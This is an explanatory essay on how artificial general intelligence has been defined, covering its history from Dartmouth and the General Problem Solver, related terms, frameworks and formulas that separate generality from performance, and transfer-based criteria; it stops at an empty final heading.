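# Defining artificial general intelligence, and the problem of defining intelligence without reference to humans

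## Narrow AI, general AI and where the distinction came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that would be competent across a wide range of tasks, including tasks its builders never had in mind. Narrow AI is competent at only one task or a small family of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a standard example of narrow AI. It could do nothing but play chess, and it did so mostly by brute force. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, estimated in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that beating a champion this way takes a machine that can look at 200 million positions a second. ChatGPT, by contrast, will attempt a cover letter, a bug fix, an explanation of the Sicilian Defence and a plan for a week in Lisbon.

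"Narrow" and "general" describe the range of tasks a system can do. A narrow system may be extremely good at its one task, as Deep Blue was at chess. A general system is competent at many kinds of task, and much of the disagreement is about how many kinds are required. Range is also distinct from skill, since a system might attempt nearly everything and do most of it badly.

In AI, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers rather than on rules that a programmer wrote one by one. During training, developers run the model on many examples and adjust those numbers slightly each time to improve the output. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare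 systems. "Generative AI" means models that produce text, images and other content. The phrase is easy to confuse with AGI, but as Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence* points out, being able to generate content does not by itself make a system's intelligence general.

### From Dartmouth to the General Problem Solver

AI research began with broad aims. On 31 August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues requested funding for a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College the following summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The researchers wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, improve themselves, and solve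 problems "now reserved for humans". The Rockefeller Foundation provided only half of the money, according to Judith Hertog in the *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*, and about 20 scientists took part over eight weeks in 1956.

Given these aims, the proposers didn't need the word "general", but they did refer to humans to specify which problems they meant. Nils Nilsson's 1971 textbook, quoted in a University at Buffalo collection of definitions, similarly described the goal of AI as building machines that perform "tasks normally requiring human intelligence".

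The first program with "general" in its name was the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology began work on it in 1957. They had already written the Logic Theorist, which found proofs in symbolic logic but used methods closely tied to that subject. They intended GPS to apply one set of methods to many subjects.

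Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959), in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, explained how the General Problem Solver (GPS) worked. GPS handles problems made up of objects and operators, where an operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. Given a starting object and a target, GPS looks for a difference between them, picks an operator that tends to reduce that kind of difference, and tries to apply it. If the operator can't be applied, GPS treats making it applicable as a smaller problem, which it tries to solve in the same way. The paper calls this means-ends analysis and illustrates it with a parent taking a child to nursery school. The parent needs to reduce the distance to the school, which a car can do, but the car needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can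 reach the shop by telephone.

One of the worked examples asks the program to turn the logical expression R · (¬P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P) · R. (The dot means "and", ¬ means "not", ⊃ means "if … then" and ∨ means "or".)

1. R is on the wrong side, so GPS swaps the two halves and gets (¬P ⊃ Q) · R.
2. The left half has an "if … then" where the target has an "or". GPS tries one rewriting rule, rejects it because it leads to a problem no easier than the one at hand, and finds another that gives (P ∨ Q) · R.
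3. P and Q are in the wrong order. Another swap gives (Q ∨ P) · R, which is the target.

With a different set of definitions, GPS used the same methods to prove that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, in 33 goals and subgoals. Newell, Shaw and Simon called GPS general only because they had separated its problem-solving methods from the subject matter, so the same methods could be applied to different subjects.

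But for each new field, a person had to define the objects, the operators and the kinds of difference, give GPS a way of connecting differences with operators, and rank the differences by importance. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in their history of Newell's research, *In Pursuit of Mind*, count this among the program's main weaknesses. They argue that knowing which features of a situation matter and which to ignore is a key part of solving any problem, and that GPS never addressed it. The parent in the nursery-school example has already worked out that distance and batteries are relevant and that the colour of the car is not. Newell, Shaw and Simon expressed "some hope" that GPS might manage this sort of everyday reasoning, but they had only shown it working on logic and school mathematics. The method was general in the sense that it did not depend on the subject, but the program's name made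 it easy to confuse this with the range of problems it could actually solve.

GPS was also modeled on humans. Its developers had asked American college sophomores to think aloud while solving logic problems, and they built the program to reproduce what the students said and wrote. GPS was meant to solve problems in general, but it was also a theory of how these students solved them.

### The turn to specialised systems

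Forecasts stayed ambitious. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth proposers, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The working systems of the next two decades performed much more limited tasks well. Many were expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with specialists.

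McCarthy's example is MYCIN, a 1974 program for diagnosing bacterial blood infections and recommending treatments. It outperformed both medical students and practising doctors, as long as its users respected its severe limits. MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, doctors, hospitals, recovery or death, so its users had to supply the common sense. The experts whose knowledge went into the program knew about all of these things, and McCarthy concluded that the people who interviewed them had forced their knowledge into a predetermined framework.

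Something similar happened in Newell's own group. In the mid-1970s it set out to build a very large system that would acquire all its knowledge through instruction, without anyone writing individual rules. Newell later called the project "a first-class failure". A member of the group, John McDermott, went on to build R1, a specialised system for configuring Digital Equipment Corporation's computers. Laird and Rosenbloom report that part of the motive was teasing from a rival group at Stanford, because the methods Newell's group favoured had never been tried on a real task. The field's move towards specialised systems is understandable, because they had customers and clear measures of success.

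McCarthy thought this had harmed the field. The Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study inheritance. In McCarthy's view, the competitive and commercial side of computer chess had crowded out the science, as if geneticists had started breeding flies for races. Chess programs got better at winning by doing more computation, and researchers learned little from them about how people play well with much less.

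### Who coined "AGI"

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a poster that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland prepared for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. It examines how new technologies might destabilise relations between the great powers. Gubrud defined advanced AGI as AI that equals or exceeds the human brain in speed and complexity, can take in general knowledge and reason with it, and can do the work of a human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Such systems did not have to be "conscious" or copy the brain's design. What mattered to Gubrud was that they could replace people, because a state whose machines could run the mines and factories, fly the aircraft and plan the battles could order its war machine into action without delay or resistance.

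The term did not catch on, and a second group arrived at it independently. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. They knew their working title, "Real AI", would annoy people because narrow AI is also real. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), Goertzel recalls emailing friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the other suggestions, and he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He remembers the book appearing in 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates the term's popularisation to 2007.

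The name "AGI" also helped bring researchers together. Goertzel told Muehlhauser in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that many researchers in the early 2000s had ambitions of this kind but kept quiet to protect their reputations. A workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and a first full conference in Memphis in 2008 gave them somewhere to meet. Goertzel acknowledged that a main aim was to attract money and collaborators to his own projects. He also wanted the conferences to be neutral about methods, so that logicians, brain modellers and mathematicians could all come. This probably helped recruitment, but it also meant that "AGI" spread as the name of a goal among people who had not agreed on what would count as reaching it.

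Goertzel acknowledges that the name has faults. No real system will be equally good at every kind of problem, so "general" can only be a matter of degree, and nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Goertzel also lists advantages, including that the name echoes the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure in people.

### Strong AI, human-level AI and superintelligence

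Three other terms are often used in place of AGI. Around 2002 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using one of them, "strong AI", for roughly what Goertzel had in mind. Goertzel and Pennachin avoided it, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair name for Deep Blue, and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" to mean something else.

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980. Strong AI is the thesis that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind and understand things. Weak AI is the modest view that programs are useful tools for studying the mind. Searle named the strong thesis to attack it, with an argument known as the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings. The answers might satisfy a Chinese speaker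 outside, yet the person in the room understands none of them, and Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position. Whether or not the argument works, it concerns what goes on inside a machine, while AGI concerns what the machine can do. A chess program with a mind would prove strong AI right but still be narrow, and a system could meet Gubrud's definition of AGI without having a mind.

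"Human-level AI" is closer to AGI, and many writers treat the two as synonyms. McCarthy described the field's ultimate aim as programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans do. This requires a level of performance as well as breadth, so a system that could attempt almost any task, but less well than most people, would be general without being human-level. Machines also may not have a single level to compare with that of humans. McCarthy observed that programs may have some abilities that children develop only as teenagers while lacking some that two-year-olds have. He thought IQ did not help, because the ability to repeat back a long string of digits correlates with other mental abilities in children but is trivial for even a very limited computer.

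Superintelligence means ability far beyond that of humans. The essay *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from Marine Corps University, uses "superintelligence", "AGI" and "strong AI" for an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in every relevant domain. Gubrud's paper suggests why people treat AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. A machine that merely matched a human thinker would not tire, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and would not need twenty years of education for each new copy, so it would probably surpass human capability. This prediction about what would follow from AGI may well be right, but defining AGI as superhuman would make it true by definition.

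### McCarthy's "Not yet"

All of these terms except Searle's compare AI with people. Gubrud's AGI does the work of human brains, human-level AI matches them and superintelligence exceeds them. McCarthy considered whether anyone could avoid this comparison in a set of questions and answers for lay readers, which he first published in January 1998 and was still revising in November 2007.

McCarthy defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", adding that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. He mentions humans only as one example, but his way of telling how much intelligence a program has depends on human performance. Deep Blue achieved its goal, yet McCarthy held that chess programs substitute large amounts of computation for understanding, because human players win with far less. His general rule was that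 wherever people outperform computers, or computers need a great deal of computation to keep up with people, the programmers have not understood the mechanisms that the task requires.

McCarthy next asked in the article whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that does not depend on relating it to human intelligence. He answered "Not yet," because researchers could not say in general terms which kinds of computation they wanted to call intelligent.

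## Generality and performance as two separate dimensions

McCarthy could not define intelligence without reference to people, but we can describe a system without using the word, by how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it can do almost nothing else. The first version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, attempted almost anything but got much of it wrong. Neither fits well on a single scale from less to more advanced, because each is strong on one dimension and weak on the other.

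### The Levels of AGI grid

The best-known attempt to separate generality from performance is Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It sorts systems into a grid, with performance down the side and generality across the top. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, was a co-author.

Performance here means how a system compares with people at a given task. Generality means the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen level of performance. The grid has only two columns for generality, "narrow" and "general", and the general column requires a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

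| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | no percentile | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson; language models on short essays and simple code | none yet |
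| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; the chess program Stockfish | none yet |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, and therefore classified them as "Emerging AGI".

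The same models therefore appear in the grid twice, as general systems at Level 1 and as narrow ones at Level 2. If generality is defined as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, then a system's breadth depends on the standard. In 2023, ChatGPT matched an unskilled person on a wide range of tasks but the median skilled adult on only a narrow range. The two dimensions are separate, but a claim about breadth must specify a level of performance.

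Morris and colleagues based the grid on six principles, which they drew from a review of nine earlier definitions:

- A definition of AGI should concern what a system can do and not how it does it, which rules out consciousness (and Searle's strong AI) as a requirement.
- It should cover both generality and performance.
- It should require cognitive tasks, along with "metacognitive" ones such as learning a skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
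- Showing that a system could do the work should be enough, even if nobody has deployed it, since laws and social resistance can hold up a capable system.
- The test tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if other tasks are easier to score.
- The definition should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finish line.

The last principle allows rival definitions of AGI to fit on the same grid. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because of the range of tasks they could do. Morris and colleagues place this definition at Level 1 and OpenAI's, which requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, at Level 4. Some of the disagreement about whether AGI exists may therefore be about which level people mean.

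Judged by performance alone, a calculator belongs at Level 5 in the grid's narrow column, but Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0. Level 0 therefore depends on what sort of machine something is, which is hard to reconcile with their first principle.

A system's percentile also depends on which people the evaluators compare it with, so its place on the grid can change even if the system does not. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. But most people are not skilled at drawing, and the definition calls for a comparison with people who are. DALL-E 2 often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and it might have rated lower against working illustrators.

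The general column is the least finished part. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks belong in it and what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, because individual people are generally intelligent without being consistent at everything. Scientific American pointed out that they also did not say how many tasks separate narrow from general or how to measure the human skill levels. Morris answered that choosing the right tasks is still an active area of research. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), starts from a list of human cognitive abilities instead. According to Google's announcement of the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, evaluators would compare systems with a demographically representative sample of adults. This specifies the comparison group, but that group differs from the skilled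 adults of 2023 and is probably easier to beat.

### Five grades of breadth

The grid's narrow column puts Deep Blue together with Alexa, which plays music, sets timers and answers questions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, objected to treating generality as something that a system either has or lacks. Their concern was practical. A specialised system can do serious harm in its own field but is unlikely to affect many sectors at once, whereas a general one can, so regulators need to know how general a system is. They proposed five grades, plus a zero for systems that can't do any task:

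1. The agent masters one task, such as a single game, and can't carry its ability over even to closely related ones.
2. It masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
3. It works successfully in several domains that call on different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
4. It works successfully in most domains of human cognitive tasks.
5. It can do the full range of human cognitive tasks.

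Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave AlphaGo grade 1 for generality and Waymo's self-driving car grade 2. They gave grade 3 to both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model from Anthropic that could also operate a computer. They rated Claude higher on the other three properties they assessed: autonomy, effect on its surroundings and the complexity of the goals it could pursue. A system can evidently improve a good deal without becoming more general on this scale.

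The five grades improve on two columns, but they do not cleanly separate breadth from skill. The lower grades require "mastery" and the higher ones only success, with no threshold for either, so it is unclear what grade a system that does everything badly should get. The grades also depend on how one counts domains. A program that plays Go and chess looks broader if they count as two domains than if they count as one. The top two grades are defined as shares of what humans can do, so any abilities a machine has that people lack would not count toward them.

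### Averaging over a task distribution

A formula can replace the grades with a number. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality, which they define as expected performance over a task distribution. Give every task t a weight Q(t), so that the weights add up to 1, and let f(t) be the system's score on that task, from 0 to 1. Then

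generality = Σ Q(t) · f(t)

which is a weighted average of the scores.

Suppose a system's overall score is its weighted average over 100 tasks, one of which is arithmetic. With equal weights, a calculator gets 0.01 and a chatbot that scores 0.4 on every task gets 0.4, which seems the right order. But a bundle of 40 specialised programs, each perfect at its own task and useless at the rest, also gets 0.4. If arithmetic carries 90% of the weight, the calculator gets 0.9 and the chatbot still gets 0.4. The result depends on the weights as much as on the scores, and no choice of weights is neutral.

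Dhar and colleagues see it as an advantage that their definition needs no fixed list of important tasks. They illustrate this with engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer optimises for the average over all three sports and succeeds, while another focuses on handball and badminton and builds a robot that fails at polo. But the first engineer succeeds because polo was in the distribution from the start. It is not obvious that the first robot would do better than the second at a fourth sport.

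Evaluators have to estimate the average from a sample of tasks. Dhar and colleagues argue that the error shrinks as the total number of questions across all tasks grows. But one step in their proof has a separate term that shrinks only as the number of tasks grows. This term is the important one for measuring breadth, because adding more arithmetic questions doesn't test whether a system can translate a poem.

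Dhar and colleagues themselves say that an average is not enough. Two systems can have the same average even if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They therefore turn to an earlier measure that takes difficulty into account.

### Solving everything up to a given difficulty

That measure comes from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They first considered calling a system general if its scores are even across tasks, but rejected this using an invented example in which two agents both average 0.625 on six tasks. The first agent has fairly even scores but fails every item from one subject area, including the easy ones. The second fails two tasks completely, but all its failures are on harder items. The first agent's even scores came from how the items happened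 to be grouped into tasks.

Their alternative is to call an agent general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty. For example, three agents might take a test with ten levels of difficulty and ten tasks at each level. Agent A solves every task in levels 1 to 5 and none above. Agent B solves half the tasks at every level. Agent C solves nothing in levels 1 to 5 and everything in levels 6 to 10. All three solve 50 of the 100 tasks, so an equally weighted average gives them the same score.

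Let p(h) be the share of tasks at difficulty level h that an agent solves. Level 1 covers difficulties from 0 to 1, level 2 covers those from 1 to 2, and so on. The calculation has four steps.

1. Capability is the area under the curve: K = ∫ p(h) dh.
2. The moment M = ∫ h · p(h) dh is larger when the agent's successes lie at harder levels.
3. Spread is S = √(2M − K²). An agent that solves everything up to K and nothing beyond has M = K²/2, which is the lowest value possible for that capability, so its spread is zero.
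4. Generality is 1/S.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale the result to run from −1 to +1, where 0 means that an agent's success is unrelated to difficulty.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves | all of levels 1–5 | half of every level | all of levels 6–10 |
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Capability K | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Moment M | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| Spread S | 0 | 5 | 7.1 |
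| Generality 1/S | infinite | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Rescaled generality | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Only A is general in this sense. Generality is useful in practice because it makes an agent's results predictable. Anyone who knows that A is perfectly general with a capability of 5 can predict all 100 of its results, whereas a prediction of B's result on any one task has only a 50% chance of being right. If two agents are both perfectly general, the more capable one solves every task that the other solves.

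Dhar and colleagues adopt this measure but calculate the spread by adding up the squared distances of an agent's successes from their average difficulty. This produces strange results. Agent C is exactly as general as agent A, and an agent that solved everything up to level 8 would be slightly less general than B. The 2021 formula seems clearly better.

Both versions still require choosing a wide range of tasks. If the test consists only of multiplications ordered by length, a calculator with an eight-digit display solves all those that fit on the display and no others, so it counts as perfectly general. Its generality drops only when the test also includes easy tasks of other kinds, such as naming the colour of a banana.

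### Results for people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to various tests. In a maze test, 496 people had an average rescaled generality of 0.31. About 13% of them scored below zero, meaning they tended to fail on the easier mazes. On letter series, which ask for the next or a missing letter, 48 people averaged 0.45. Two programs that looked for simple arithmetic patterns in the letters were very capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that fitted their pattern but missed easy ones that did not.

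In a test of recognising distorted images, humans were both more capable and more general than macaques and six types of neural network. Humans and macaques were right more than 60% of the time on all the easiest images, but none of the networks were. The comparison is rough because it pooled 1,472 people and only five monkeys and covered a small range of difficulty. But in a set of simple environments where the task was to learn by trial and error, learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

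The least general group was ten rats that had to tell a new smell from as many as 71 earlier ones. They averaged 0.28, and most did about equally well however many smells they had to remember.

These tests also show how independently the two dimensions vary. Among the people solving mazes, the correlation between capability and generality was 0.03, which is almost zero. Spearman's law of diminishing returns, an old hypothesis in psychology, implies that generality should fall as capability rises. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a clear sign of this in only one of 13 comparisons, the one involving programs that classify iris flowers. The correlation was strongly positive only for image recognition, and they suspect that the design of that experiment produced the result.

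### Who decides what is difficult

The rats may have scored low because their memory for smells is patchy, or because the number of smells is not what makes the task hard for them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that average generality partly reflects how well the chosen measure of difficulty explains a group's behaviour. Scores from different tests therefore can't be ranked against each other.

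The order of the tasks matters a great deal. If we reverse it, agent C becomes perfectly general and agent A becomes the least general of the three. The reversal has some basis in Moravec's paradox, which is that things people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Scientific American gives the example of computers that do complex mathematics while most robots struggle to fold laundry. A machine may look like agent C simply because people chose the order of the tasks.

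A task's difficulty can be set by how well other people or machines do on it. In one analysis of video games, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used a human player's scores as the reference, which makes the measure explicitly depend on humans again. In other cases they used only machines, but then a task's difficulty changes whenever someone adds a new machine to the group. The method is also partly guaranteed to work, because a group will always do better on average at the tasks that most of its members can solve.

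Difficulty can also be defined from the task itself. For the letter series, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used Levin's Kt, which combines the length of a program that produces the series with the time the program takes to run. This calculation doesn't use human judgments of difficulty, yet it matched what people found hard fairly well, which is good evidence that difficulty can sometimes be defined without humans. But a letter series has a short rule behind it, and it is hard to see how to do the same for comforting a child or running a meeting. There may also be several reasonable formulas, so defining difficulty without humans can still involve a choice. For the iris programs, which program counted as the most general depended on which of two difficulty measures was used.

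In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, used scales written by people. The scales cover 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 test questions on every scale, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times in the test would lower its score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

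Humans wrote the scales but are not the standard to beat, although one scale depends on how long a fully competent person would need for the task. Zhou and colleagues deny that human ratings are the gold standard, and instead check whether the ratings predict how a model will do on new questions. The ratings did this better than the alternatives they tried, especially for new types of task, which suggests that the scales capture more than their designers' own sense of what is hard. However, Zhou and colleagues tested them only on 15 language models. Because these models learn from human writing, they are probably more likely than any other machines to find the same things difficult as people do.

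## Transfer, and why doing many tasks is not enough

The grids, grades and formulas for generality are all based on which tasks a system can do, and leave out how it came to do them. Suppose two systems give the same answers to every question on a long test. One works out the answers, while the other repeats answers that its programmers typed in after seeing the questions. Both get the same generality score, but only the first is likely to handle questions that were not on the test.

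### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, took this idea about as far as it will go. He imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation about anything for an hour. A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one side's contributions are sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point, and records the list on tape. The machine then does the following:

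1. A judge types a sentence.
2. The machine finds every recorded conversation that begins with that sentence, picks one at random and types out its second sentence.
3. The judge replies.
4. The machine finds every recorded conversation that begins with those three sentences, picks one and types out its fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

This machine could discuss tax law, console a widower and make puns, but Block thought it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the tape. He compared the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until people learn that he is copying each one's moves to the other board.

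Block did not think this argument counted against every machine, even though people design them all. He answered that if people build a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence is not its parents'. Nor does a machine have to work the way a human brain does, since Martians who behaved like us but had a very different psychology would still be intelligent. Block objected only to this particular way of producing answers, and he admitted that he could say little about what a machine that works this way lacks, beyond suggesting that it might have to do with learning and abstract principles of problem solving.

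The machine is also far too big to build. By Block's rough estimate, an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking the claim that "intelligence" means the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

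That seems right about the word, but the size matters a good deal for judging real machines. A real machine that could converse this widely would have to use vastly less storage, presumably by reusing knowledge across conversations. Great breadth is therefore some evidence that a system is doing more than looking things up. It is not proof, because a real test covers only a tiny fraction of all possible conversations, and a machine could have stored the answers to that test.

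One way to rescue the definition is to require the machine to produce its answers without an explosive amount of searching. Block thought this conceded the point, since the definition would then depend on what happens inside the machine. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence comes from its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

Whichever side of that dispute is right, the machine is a poor example of generality because nothing in it carries over from one conversation to another. If someone erased every recorded conversation that mentions cricket, the machine could not discuss cricket, no matter how many conversations about baseball remained.

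### A thousand narrow systems

A more realistic example is a program that routes each request to one of a thousand narrow systems. One plays chess, another reads X-rays, another translates Finnish, and each is excellent at its job. On a test of those thousand tasks, the combined system would get a nearly perfect score. But it has no system for any other kind of request, and improving the chess program doesn't change the other 999.

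A natural reply is that this hardly matters if the bundle is big enough. Someone who wants a contract translated does not care whether the translator can also play chess, and a bundle that covered everything people wanted done would have much the same effect on the economy as a single general machine. The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) developed a version of this view, called "comprehensive AI services", in *Reframing Superintelligence*. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler treats general intelligence as something a collection of services can have even if none of them is a general agent. He also separates learning from competence. The two come together in people, but a translation system can be competent without itself being able to learn anything new.

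The reply works well as a point about economic effects. But Drexler's collection is not a fixed bundle, because it can include the service of developing new services. Given a 1,001st task, it would build a 1,001st system. The collection is general because something in it can deal with new tasks, which nothing in the simple bundle could do. If human engineers have to build the new systems, at least part of the general intelligence is theirs, as it was with Block's programmers.

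AI companies have since mostly trained one large model on broad data and adapted it to many uses, rather than building a separate system for each task. This is only economical if the tasks have enough in common for the shared training to help with most of them.

### Bees, beavers and people

Both examples suggest that a system is general only if it can use what it already has to learn or do new kinds of task, without anyone building a new part for each one. We can call this the transfer criterion. Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on learning or doing another. It is "near" when the tasks are obviously alike, such as driving a car and driving a van, and "far" when they share little on the surface.

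Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the requirement with animals. Bees make hives and beavers make dams, but neither can learn to do what the other does, while a person can learn to do both by watching them. They argued that the AI programs of the time were like these animals, since Deep Blue could not even play checkers. Together, a bee and a beaver could make both hives and dams, but neither could learn to make something new, such as a basket.

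Bostrom and Yudkowsky's other example is the Moon landing, which people managed although none of their ancestors had faced anything like a vacuum. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call it debatable whether humans are fully general, because people are plainly better at some cognitive tasks than at others. They claim only that human intelligence applies much more widely than that of other animals.

### New to the system, or new to its developers

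"New" is vague, and the AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, tried to make it more precise. Generalisation, in his informal definition, is the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those encountered before. It comes in degrees:

- **None.** A program plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position, so nothing in the game can be new to it.
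- **Local.** A system handles new examples of a task it knows. After training on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs, it can sort photographs it has not seen.
- **Broad.** A system copes with a whole category of related tasks, including situations its creators could not have foreseen. A domestic robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would be an example. In 2019 Chollet thought that arguably not even the most advanced AI systems had got this far.
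- **Extreme.** A system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met. Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly other intelligent species.

Chollet uses "generality" only for extreme generalisation across tasks within human experience, and acknowledges that this takes human cognition as the reference.

His second distinction is between situations that are new only to the system and those that are also new to its developers. When developers already know a situation, they may have built in the knowledge needed to deal with it. ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s, could solve geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, including puzzles it had never met. But its author, Evans, had already worked out how to solve that type of puzzle and written the method into the program. Chollet concludes that in such cases the developers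 are solving the test. Block's machine is the extreme case, since every conversation is new to the machine but familiar to the people who made its tape. Chollet's "developer-aware" generalisation is more demanding, because the system must handle situations that neither it nor its developers have met.

Adding more tasks to a benchmark does not by itself make it a test of generality, because developers who know the tasks in advance can prepare the system for each one. Similarly, skill at chess is impressive in a person but not necessarily in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that would also serve for other things, whereas a chess program may have no such abilities. Chollet went on to define intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and designed a set of puzzles, ARC, to test for it.

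Language models make the distinction harder to apply. They learn from so much text that their developers can't know everything in it, so a task that seems new may have a solution on a web page the model saw in training. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using unpublished problems.

### Measuring what carries over

The simplest way to measure transfer is to count the training examples it saves. Let N₀ be the number of examples a learner needs to reach a chosen standard on task B from scratch, and N₁ the number it needs if it has learned task A first. Then

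savings = (N₀ − N₁) / N₀

Suppose task A is naming birds in photographs, task B is naming mushrooms, and the standard is 90% correct. Three imaginary learners might perform as follows.

| Learner | Examples for B from scratch | Examples for B after A | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network that learns both tasks | 10,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| A router with a separate program for each task | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0% |
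| A network that has come to rely on feathers and branches | 10,000 | 12,000 | −20% |

All three eventually name 90% of the mushrooms correctly, so a test of finished performance would not distinguish them. The last one shows negative transfer, where earlier learning hinders new learning.

These savings don't count the examples used to learn task A. If learning birds took 40,000 examples, the first learner has used 42,000 by the time it has learned mushrooms, and it makes up the initial 40,000 only after five tasks that each save 8,000. Training a large language model is a similar bet that a huge amount of initial training will be made up for over thousands of later uses. The result also depends on which tasks the experimenter picks. Birds are fairly close to mushrooms and far from contract law, but there is no agreed scale for the distance between two tasks. Experimenters mostly go by what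 looks similar to people.

### Do people meet the criterion?

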